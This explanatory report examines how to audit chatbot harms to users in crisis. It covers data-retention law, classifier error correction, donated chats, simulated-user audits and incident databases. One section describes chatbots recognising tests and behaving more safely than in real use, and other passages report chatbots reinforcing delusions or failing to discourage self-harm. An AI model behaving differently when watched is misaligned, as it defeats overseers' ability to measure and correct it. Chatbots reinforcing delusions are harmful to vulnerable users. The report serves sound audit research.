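The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the strongest legal support for quick deletion, although it sets no specific deadline. Its storage limitation rule bars companies from keeping data that identifies people for longer than their purpose requires. Its purpose limitation rule requires companies to state that purpose when they collect the data and bars them from later using the data for an incompatible purpose.

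The regulation also forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The EU's Court of Justice has held that information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly still counts as sensitive. A classifier's score for suicidal thoughts would therefore probably count as health data if it were stored under a user's account, and so would many transcripts.

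A company that chose to keep everyone's transcripts in case an auditor wanted them would struggle to satisfy these rules. It would have a stronger legal basis if a law required it to keep them, because the GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, and a user's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that must be kept for that reason. But the obligation must come from the EU or a member state, so SB 1119 would not count, and neither would an American court order by itself. This conflict may explain why the agreement in the Times case let OpenAI stop holding European chats.

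The EU could not simply order companies to keep everything either. In the 2014 case *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The court objected that the directive covered practically everyone, whether or not they had any connection to serious crime, and did too little to limit access to the records. A duty to store every chatbot transcript would intrude further, because the directive did not cover what people said. But the court might be more sympathetic to an archive meant to protect users than to one meant for the police.

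A narrower duty to keep conversations could probably survive a legal challenge. The law would have to limit use of the data to auditing harm and forbid other uses, including in unrelated lawsuits. It would have to cover only a sample of users, or conversations that meet a stated test of risk, and require deletion after a fixed period. An independent body should approve each auditor's access, and the company should replace names with codes. Because the GDPR allows companies to process only the data they need, lawmakers would also have to explain why auditors need the text of conversations and not just measurements.

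The GDPR already permits longer storage for scientific research and statistics, with suitable safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to keep automatic logs for at least six months, although most chatbots fall outside that class.

Lawmakers would still have to decide whether people in the sample could refuse. The GDPR does not give users a right to object when a company processes data to meet a legal obligation, so lawmakers would have to write one into the law that requires the sample. Letting people refuse would make the sample less representative.

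## Whether automatic counts can be trusted when harm is rare

The best reason to let auditors see some of the text is that automatic counts can be badly wrong when harm is rare. A classifier that labels more than 99% of conversations correctly can still report four times as many suicidal conversations as there were. Auditors can correct the count if they know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. To find that out, somebody has to read conversations, including some the classifier did not flag.

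Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of true cases that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases. Precision depends on how common true cases are as well as on the classifier, so the same classifier could have high precision on a crisis line and very low precision on a homework app.

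### How a good classifier gives a bad count

Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 0.15% of them show suicidal intent. (OpenAI published the same figure, but as a share of weekly users.) The company's classifier correctly flags 90% of the conversations that show suicidal intent and wrongly flags 0.5% of those that don't.

| | Suicidal intent | No suicidal intent | Total |
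|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 993,507 | 993,657 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 21% of the flagged conversations are true cases. If the company counted every flag as a case, it would report a rate of 0.63%, about four times the true rate.

The false flags outnumber the true ones because ordinary conversations are so much more common. Perfect sensitivity would add only 150 true flags, but raising specificity to 99.9% would remove almost 4,000 false ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which measures rare harmful posts every day. When one view in 1,000 is of a prohibited post, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its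 classifier's instructions mainly to avoid false positives. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its figures, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

Raw counts also understate change. If the number of suicidal conversations doubled to 3,000, the classifier would flag 7,685 conversations instead of 6,343, a rise of only 21%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a stable bias distorts trends less than absolute numbers. Here the trend would at least point in the right direction, but readers of the company's report would badly underestimate the increase.

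### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have had a standard correction for this since 1978, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false positives that the classifier would produce if there were no true cases. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder, mainly to allow for the cases the classifier missed. In the example, the numerator is 0.00634 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.00134, and the denominator is 0.895. The result is 0.0015, the true rate of 0.15%.

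Such corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. After the researchers adjusted for the errors that human reviewers had found, the figure fell to 5.0%.

The formula works well only if the auditor knows the classifier's error rates very precisely. Suppose the auditor believes that specificity is 99.5% but it is really 99.4%. The classifier then flags 7,341 conversations, and the corrected rate comes out at 0.26% instead of the true 0.15%. If specificity is really 99.6%, the corrected rate is 0.04%, and if it is really 99.7%, the corrected rate is below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review that uses the same formula, sets such negative results to zero. A chatbot company that did the same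 could report in good faith that nobody had been suicidal in a month with 1,500 cases.

The corrected rate is hard to estimate precisely because its numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, 0.63% and 0.5%. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, someone would have to read about 19,000 ordinary conversations, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%. Getting the corrected rate to within 10% of the truth this way would take about a million conversations, and an auditor willing to read that many could just count the cases directly.

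The formula can fail in two other cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, as it is for a classifier that does little better than guessing. The formula also can't correct the count if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an automatic judge on AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concluded that a flag rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate.

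A better method is to read a sample of the flagged conversations. If an auditor reads 1,000 of the 6,343 and finds 213 true cases, the classifier has caught about 1,350, give or take 150. The auditor doesn't need to know the classifier's specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, uses similar reasoning when it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only within a group of reports where apparent cases are about a thousand times as common as in the population. But reading flagged conversations can't reveal how many cases the classifier missed.

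### Why auditors need conversations that nobody flagged

In the example, the classifier missed 150 suicidal conversations, and an archive like the one Adam's Law requires for children would contain few if any of them. Even if the company keeps everything, they are hard to find among the 993,657 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 1.5 of them on average, and 22% of such samples would contain none.

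An auditor who found no missed cases in the sample could still estimate an upper limit on how many there were. Under the "rule of three", if a random sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that means a rate below 0.03%, or fewer than about 298 missed cases. Since the classifier caught about 1,350, its sensitivity would be above roughly 82%. A sample of this size would be enough to expose a company that claimed 95% sensitivity but really had 60%, because the classifier would leave about 900 cases unflagged and about nine of them would be in the sample. The sample would be too small to distinguish 85% from 95%.

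Mistakes by the clinicians who read the sample can also distort the count. If they wrongly labeled one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as suicidal, they would report ten false cases in the sample of 10,000, compared with one or two real ones. A second clinician should therefore check every apparent case, which adds little work because there are so few.

Knowing which conversations the classifier flagged may also influence readers. To avoid this, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which selected mental health conversations from a larger OpenAI test set, mixed 150 conversations that an automatic screen had rejected with ones the screen had selected, and did not tell the three clinicians which were which. If the clinicians judged more than 5% of the rejected conversations relevant, the researchers searched the rest of the rejected set again. Auditors could copy the method but not the threshold, since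 5% of the unflagged conversations in the example would be almost 50,000.

### How many conversations somebody has to read

An auditor who completely distrusted the classifier could instead read a random sample of all conversations. Estimating a rate of 0.15% to within 10% of its value would require about 256,000 conversations, or about 204,000 if the auditor cared only about that particular month. The larger sample would contain about 384 true cases, and the number of cases determines the margin of error. Reading that sample at two minutes per conversation would take more than 8,500 hours.

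The classifier's count is unreliable, but its scores can still reduce how much the auditor has to read, because true cases usually score higher than ordinary conversations. The auditor can sort conversations into bands by score, read a larger share of the high bands, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The table extends the example under the assumption that most of the missed cases scored just below the threshold.

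| Score band | Conversations | True cases | Number read | Cases found, on average | Each case found counts as |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 6,343 | 1,350 | 3,000 | 638 | 2.1 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 120 | 5,000 | 30 | 4 |
| All the rest | 973,657 | 30 | 30,000 | 1 | 32 |

The auditor would read 38,000 conversations, less than a fifth of 204,000, and should still get within about 10% of the true total. Most of those conversations are in the lowest band, where harm is very rare. The auditor can't skip that band, because only reading it can show whether the classifier consistently misses some harmful conversations, such as those in which teenagers use a code word for suicide.

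Pinterest uses a more flexible version of this method. According to Dobi and colleagues, each post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, but is never zero. The company then weights each selected post by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, the share of harmful posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as large as when posts were chosen by views alone. A bad risk score does little damage to the estimate. When the researchers made the score much worse in a simulation, the average error stayed below 0.3%, although the margin of error grew by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score widened the margin more, nearly tripling it at their most aggressive setting.

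These methods work only if the company records each conversation's chance of selection. Without that record, an auditor given 38,000 conversations could not tell whether a case represented two others or 30.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes another way to combine human labels with classifier flags, called PPI++. It makes an estimate from human labels in a random sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the classifier's flag rate in the sample and its overall flag rate. In the worked example, this would reduce the amount people must read by only about a fifth, because so many of the flags are false.

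### What the published accuracy figures show

The best evidence on suicidal conversations comes from Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but the app's safety classifier did not.

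The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The judge and the classifier had both flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the true cases that the judge found.

Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing what either system had decided, and found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55% and its specificity 99.2%. These results are good, but with only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Its specificity could be from 98.1% to 99.7%, or 3,000 to 19,000 false flags in the worked example. The base rate on Ash was also much higher, at 1%, and at 0.15% the same judge's precision would fall to about 15%.

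All six users had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. That limit would still allow up to 5,000 failures in a million conversations, more than three times the number of suicidal conversations in the example. The researchers acknowledge that their random sample could have missed rarer failures.

For delusions, the most useful figures come from Moore and colleagues, who compared their language model's labels with those of human readers. The figures cover all 28 of their codes, only one of which was delusional thinking. On 280 random messages, the model found 76% of what the readers found, but only 39% of its positive labels were right. When the researchers added 280 messages chosen because the model had marked them, the figures rose to 96% and 61%. A test set with many likely cases can therefore make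 a classifier look much better than it would in an audit.

The model did better on suicidal messages, for which the researchers set a stricter threshold. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had marked, a precision of 85%. That check could not show how many suicidal messages the model had missed.

The evidence on emotional reliance is the weakest. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers for reliance, attachment and five other qualities on only 50 conversations labeled by one person. The classifiers chose exactly the same severity level as that person 74% of the time. Severe cases are so rare that a test on 50 conversations can't show whether most of the "severe" labels in ordinary use are false.

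Phang and colleagues note that flagging a whole conversation because of one message also makes false positives more likely in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of messages has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a ten-message conversation and a 63% chance of wrongly flagging one with 200 messages. People who depend on a chatbot probably have longer conversations, so this error could easily be mistaken for evidence of dependence. The researchers adjusted for it in a separate analysis.

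*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of real conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, shows a similar problem. Its classifier found 78% of the conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves, rather than asking questions or getting something done. But only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there.

Some flags that look like errors are intentional. According to Anthropic, the classifier that decides when to show a crisis banner on Claude also flags fictional stories about suicide. That is a sensible way to offer help, but an auditor who used the number of banners to count people at risk would overcount them.

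#### Whether clinicians agree with one another

All these tests treat human judgment as the truth, so they can be only as good as the agreement between the labelers. In the Ash study, two clinicians agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed. They had to decide only whether the user had mentioned suicide or self-harm and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources.

Clinicians agree less about whether a reply was good. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, reports an agreement score of 0.55 among three clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The clinicians often disagreed about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Practice sessions helped but did not resolve the disagreements.

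Automatic judges of chatbots' replies have improved quickly. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test built on simulated conversations about suicide risk, the judge matched clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the question. It also gave the top rating far too often, 88% of the time compared with 46% for clinicians. A few months later, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reported that newer versions of the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with scores of around 0.8 for both. This result does not establish whether the judge would do as well on real conversations.

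Labelers may disagree about what counts as a sign of dependence. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested whether a language model and a human coder could agree on when a chatbot had accepted a user's wish to talk only to it. An auditor of dependence would want to count such replies, but the agreement score was 0.28, so the researchers dropped the measure.

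Auditors should start with questions that clinicians can answer consistently, such as whether the chatbot referred a suicidal user to a crisis line. A headline rate of "unhealthy reliance" is much harder to defend if two careful readers would apply the definition differently.

### What happens when the classifier changes

The Ash study shows how a change of method can look like a change in users. The judge flagged 576 of the 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 224 of the 10,000 from December, a fall of 61%. Between the two months, the researchers had raised the threshold for a flag from one positive run in four to three in four because the clinicians could not keep up with the false positives. They had kept the number of positive runs for each September conversation, and 258 of those conversations met the new threshold, so the like-for-like fall was about 13%.

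Stored scores were enough in that case because only the threshold had changed. If the company replaces the classifier, it needs the text of the conversations. Suppose the company in the worked example switches to a classifier with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.8%. It would flag 3,347 conversations a month instead of 6,343, and suicidal intent would seem to have fallen by almost half even though the actual rate hadn't changed.

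To make the two years comparable, the company could run the new classifier on a random sample of last year's conversations, without anyone having to read them. In a sample of 100,000, the old classifier would have flagged about 634, and the new one would flag about 335, give or take 36. That matches this year's rate, which would show that the fall came from the change of classifier.

Pinterest occasionally relabels old samples for this reason, according to Dobi and colleagues. It also records which model, instructions and policy produced each label, and when it updates its risk score, it runs the old and new versions side by side.

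Rescoring applies the same test to both years, but the test may not work equally well on both. Users' slang changes, and so do the chatbot's replies when the company installs a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that an auditor who reuses error rates measured on one model's replies assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on another's. The auditor should therefore have clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations and some unflagged ones from each year before treating a difference between the years as real.

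## Whether donated chats and simulated users can replace company records

An auditor can't check a company's counts without conversations, and the company may refuse to share them or may have deleted them. Researchers can instead ask users to donate their chats, or have a language model play a troubled user and see how the chatbot responds. Neither approach needs a new law or the company's permission. If these methods worked well enough, lawmakers would have little reason to make companies keep intimate conversations.

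### Chats that users donate

The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Companies must respond within a month (*Data Portability Revisited*, 2026). Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used this right to build a dataset called InVivoGPT. They recruited 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant requested a copy of their data from OpenAI and uploaded the conversations to the researchers' site, leaving out the file with their name and contact details. Participants received $5 for the conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and optional files. About half of them lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives them no rights. The method therefore also depends on OpenAI letting people elsewhere download their data.

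The donated chats go back to December 2022, and the average participant had used ChatGPT over a period of 714 days. No trial of chatbot use has followed people for nearly that long. Karnam and colleagues could see, for example, that the share of conversations in which people followed a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The paper is about how chatbots search the web, not harm, but it shows that donation can cover several companies at once. ChatGPT accounted for just over half of the users and 84% of the conversations.

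Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension to collect Character.AI chats for *The Rise of AI Companions*. It saved a user's chats as a file and let the user remove sensitive passages before sending anything, according to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Of the 1,131 adults who completed the researchers' survey, 237 donated chats for an extra $20.

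The donated chats revealed companionship use that the survey alone would have missed. Only 11.8% of the people surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 92.9% of the donors shared at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so the 92.9% figure probably overstates how many donors had a companion in the usual sense.

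WildChat is an older, public collection of chats from people who used a third-party chatbot built on OpenAI's models and knew researchers would see what they wrote. It has far more users than the donated collections, but about 95% of them had only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues therefore also compared their participants with 300 of WildChat's most active users.

The table shows how much conversation length varies. An exchange is one user message and one reply. The last two averages are approximate because those studies counted single messages.

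| Collection | Users | Conversations | Average exchanges per conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildChat, all users | 2,641,054 | 4,743,336 | 1.7 |
| WildChat, active users | 300 | 125,495 | 2.6 |
| InVivoGPT | 300 | 138,231 | 6.0 |
| Four chatbots | 613 | 171,264 | 4.9 |
| Character.AI donors | 237 | 4,664 | 50 |
| Users who reported delusional spirals | 19 | 4,761 | 41 |

Small differences in the table mean little. The ChatGPT part of the four-chatbot collection includes the InVivoGPT participants and ten others, yet it has fewer exchanges in total, so the researchers must have counted or filtered them differently. The Character.AI donors chose which chats to share and may have picked long ones. But the gap between 1.7 exchanges and 50 is too large for these differences in method and selection to explain. An auditor who relied on WildChat would rarely see the long conversations in which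 people confide in a companion.

Chats that people post online are even less representative. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats from Reddit. The average screenshot showed about three exchanges, and people presumably posted them because they found them funny, touching or alarming.

### Who is missing from donated chats

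InVivoGPT and the Character.AI study include no children. InVivoGPT also required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which would exclude someone who turned to ChatGPT only during one terrible month.

In the Character.AI study, people with lower well-being were more likely to donate their chats, as were those who told chatbots more about themselves, but the most intensive users were less likely to. People in crisis are also unlikely to be filling in paid surveys. An auditor therefore couldn't tell whether a rate of harm calculated from the donors was too high or too low.

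Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model to try to correct for differences between people who donated their chats and people who didn't. The model estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results. But the equation in the supplement predicts donation only from age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. It leaves out well-being and self-disclosure, even though both were related to who donated.

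Users who have died can't donate their chats, and their families can donate them only if they can get into the account. The logs in the study of delusional spirals came from users and relatives, and one of the 19 people had died by suicide. Moore and colleagues warn that such logs often don't cover a person's whole history with chatbots. Deleted chats are also missing. Even a random sample of 300 donors would be too small to study rare harms.

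#### What an export leaves out

Besides the text, a ChatGPT export gives the time of each message and the model that replied, and it can show when ChatGPT saved something to its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which uses InVivoGPT data, reports traces of these saves for 65 of 80 participants. Exports are enough to investigate, for instance, whether replies to sad messages changed when a new model arrived.

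But the files that Karnam and colleagues describe include no safety flags, risk scores, system instructions or thresholds. If the 17-year-old who wrote at 1:40 a.m. donated her chats after turning 18, a researcher could see that ChatGPT never showed her a crisis line but could not tell why.

She might be able to demand the missing records. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which seems to include a suicide risk score attached to her account. However, *Data Portability Revisited* takes the debatable view that the right of access does not cover data that a company derives about a person.

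Researchers lose some information themselves. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study based on ChatGPT exports, the final dataset has only a user code, the session's title and identifier, the time and the text, so it doesn't record which model replied. Moore and colleagues could not work out which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

Donated chats also raise the same privacy problems as company archives. *How People Use ChatGPT* describes a careful approach, in which a script removes names and email addresses in the donor's browser before the upload. The researchers will not publish the conversations, but academics can apply to see a subset. Karnam and colleagues will delete their data within three years of finishing the project, after which nobody will be able to check their findings against the conversations.

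### Audits with simulated users

Simulation avoids these problems because it involves no real person. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a system called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. One language model plays a person with a psychological vulnerability, a chatbot replies, and another model scores the replies for risk.

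Three psychiatrists helped write the 30 user profiles, each of which combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or becoming close to the chatbot. The researchers ran each profile three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges and stopped early if the model playing the user rated the chatbot as having failed.

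Concerning behavior was common. It was worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and when users tried to rely on the chatbot emotionally, glorified extreme states or wanted help with risky plans. It usually increased as a conversation went on. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5, the next best, averaged 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. All nine models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking.

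Simulation also allows experiments that would be unethical with patients. The researchers went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five exchanges were also safer, by an average of 0.41 points. This is better evidence of cause than anything in a company's logs, but it concerns only what the chatbot says, because a simulated user can't become dependent on a chatbot or stop seeing friends.

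The clinical validation of the automatic judge is moderately strong. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but the clinicians disagreed a lot. Microsoft AI, which makes a competing chatbot, funded this part of the study.

The exact scores also depend on which models run the audit. An Anthropic model played the users and Anthropic models scored the replies, which might have favored Claude. When the researchers repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still lower than any other chatbot's original score. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers don't report repeating the audit with GPT-5 for the other chatbots.

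None of these scores shows how often chatbots harm real users, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and nobody knows how many real users behave like them. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor," but a test designed to make chatbots fail could easily find more failures than ordinary conversations would.

### The chatbot people use and the model auditors test

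SIM-VAIL accessed the models through developer interfaces, or APIs. This is the usual method, because a program can hold hundreds of conversations without anybody typing. But a chatbot app adds its own instructions, safety filters and memory, which can change how the model behaves.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API with the same models in ChatGPT. They took 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and strange scientific theories from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, and had a language model play the user for 20 exchanges in each conversation. For the ChatGPT tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so the results should have been similar.

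GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as it did in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed somewhat more harmful behavior in ChatGPT than through the API, though the gap was smaller. An auditor therefore can't test the API and apply a standard correction to the results. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the exact ratios are uncertain, especially the 40-fold difference in referrals, but the researchers found the same overall pattern whichever graders they used.

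The app's hidden instructions are one likely reason. Amani and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 1,000 prompts, and it searched the web for 634 of them. When they added the instructions written for another OpenAI model, it searched for only 478 of them. Web searches have little to do with delusions, but the experiment shows that a model can behave quite differently under different instructions.

#### Same name, different behavior

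A model can also change while keeping its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with SpiralBench's original August results for the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior (such as pushing back or calming the user down). By October, helpful behavior was about ten times as common as harmful behavior. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so different testing methods probably don't explain the shift.

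OpenAI had probably updated the model, perhaps for the better, but an outsider would know only that something had changed between August and October. A parent whose child used ChatGPT in September could not tell which set of results applied. A configuration record would show which one did.

The tests in ChatGPT were more realistic than API tests but still artificial. The researchers used temporary chats, so the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and the 20-exchange conversations were short compared with the donated companion chats. The simulated users could also be implausible. One said it had called a crisis line, then kept chatting from an ambulance and the hospital, and ChatGPT responded as if nothing were odd.

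### When a chatbot recognizes the test

A simulated audit is useful only if the chatbot treats the simulated user as it would treat a real one. A chatbot that is more careful when it suspects a test will look safer in the audit than it is. Researchers call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this awareness "could invalidate the relationship between evaluation and deployment."

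When asked, leading models can tell whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use at rates well above chance, according to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). It is less clear how much this ability affects their behavior. Some studies found that models behave more safely when they mention being tested, and one suggests that they may do so even without mentioning it. Another found that adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers of models with publicly available weights.

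Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized the audit, but this is only mildly reassuring. SIM-VAIL is built on an auditing tool called Petri. Petri's standard scoring instructions, reproduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), mainly cover chatbots that explicitly say they are in a test or a role-play, so a chatbot that noticed but didn't say so would not count. The clinicians thought only 1% of the exchanges were clearly artificial, but a model may detect signs that clinicians miss.

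The best check would be to compare how the chatbot replies to simulated users with how it replies to similar real users. Only the company has enough real conversations to do this well.

### Replaying real conversations to new models

Some researchers combine donation and simulation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. They gave newer models each excerpt, ending with one of the user's messages, and scored the model's reply. Because the user's messages were real, the test did not rely on a language model to imitate a deluded person.

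The method can show whether new models would handle old crises better. On the same excerpts, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies. This was a large improvement over GPT-4o, which did so in 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies that could be traced to a model. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but that is a less fair baseline because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly.

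The replays also show that short simulations can underestimate harm. The main test used excerpts of up to 20 messages, about as long as SIM-VAIL's longest conversations. When the researchers added the 350 preceding messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A replay can't show what the user would have done next, because after each new reply the researchers return to the original transcript, where the user is still answering the old chatbot. If GPT-5.4's reply would have persuaded someone to call a friend, the test would not detect it. The method also needs real logs from people who came to harm. The researchers could not release the longer histories because they could not reliably remove identifying details.

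### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories, are another source that doesn't depend on companies. Mengesha and colleagues searched one run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight reports from 2024 and 77 from 2025.

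Many of the reports covered the same events or discussed the risk in general, so the almost tenfold increase in reports doesn't show that chatbots had become almost ten times as dangerous. After the researchers removed these reports, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

They found the opposite problem in the AI Incident Database, where a single entry can stand for thousands of people. It had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but an automatic tool estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these instances came from two entries about whole platforms, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users.

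Calculating a rate of harm requires a reasonably complete count of the harm and a count of the people who could have been harmed or the conversations in which it could have happened. Incident databases provide neither. A rise in reports may mean that chatbots caused more harm, that more people used them or that journalists became more interested. The databases overrepresent deaths and lawsuits reported in English, so someone who slowly withdraws from friends is unlikely to appear in them. The databases can still show that a kind of harm has happened and help auditors decide what to look for.

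Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate the rate from other public sources. They calculated that Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they calculated about 12 million such conversations and 4 million bad responses. On these figures, total harm grew, but the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

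These estimates rely heavily on numbers that OpenAI chose to publish. The researchers took OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users and applied it to every chatbot. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The researchers conclude that measuring this kind of harm requires surveys and data from the companies.

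### What outsiders can learn without the company

Simulation is often enough to show whether a chatbot responds safely to a certain kind of user, as long as the auditor tests the actual app, uses long conversations and repeats the test after every update. It is the quickest way to find out whether a new model will go along with a manic user's plan to stop sleeping. Auditors still need to check a good result against real conversations, because the chatbot may have detected the test and behaved more safely than usual.

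Donated chat histories are better than simulated users for studying how people come to depend on chatbots, especially if researchers also survey the donors. The histories can reveal patterns that nobody thought to simulate, such as the ritual messages that some users pasted into new chats. But they can't show how common a pattern is among all users, or among teenagers.

Auditors need the company's records to find out how many people in distress the safety system missed. Only the company can supply a random sample that includes people who would never donate their chats, along with the configuration records needed to explain the misses.

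Simulated users could help with part of this work, which is checking whether a company's safety classifier catches dangerous messages. An auditor could open ordinary accounts, send messages that clearly call for a crisis referral, and then ask the company for its safety log of those accounts. Because the auditor would know which messages were dangerous, they could use the log to count how many the classifier had caught. But the company would have to keep the log long enough for the auditor to ask for it.

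## Whether a right of access works without a duty to keep records

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, gives approved researchers a legal route to unpublished data from the largest services, including logs of this kind. But it does not require those services to keep conversations or safety logs in case someone later asks for them. A company that has already deleted them can probably lawfully reply that it has nothing to provide.

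On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The designation brings extra duties that no generative AI service had come under before, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so in early December 2026 researchers still can't use the Act to demand ChatGPT's private data. Specialist companion apps are much smaller, and the duties don't apply to services below the threshold.

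### What OpenAI will have to do

Every year, OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include serious harm to users' mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also assess these risks before adding any feature, possibly including a more expressive voice or a longer memory, that is likely to have a critical effect on them. The Act doesn't mention emotional dependence or suicidal users, but both seem to be covered if the harm is widespread enough to be systemic.

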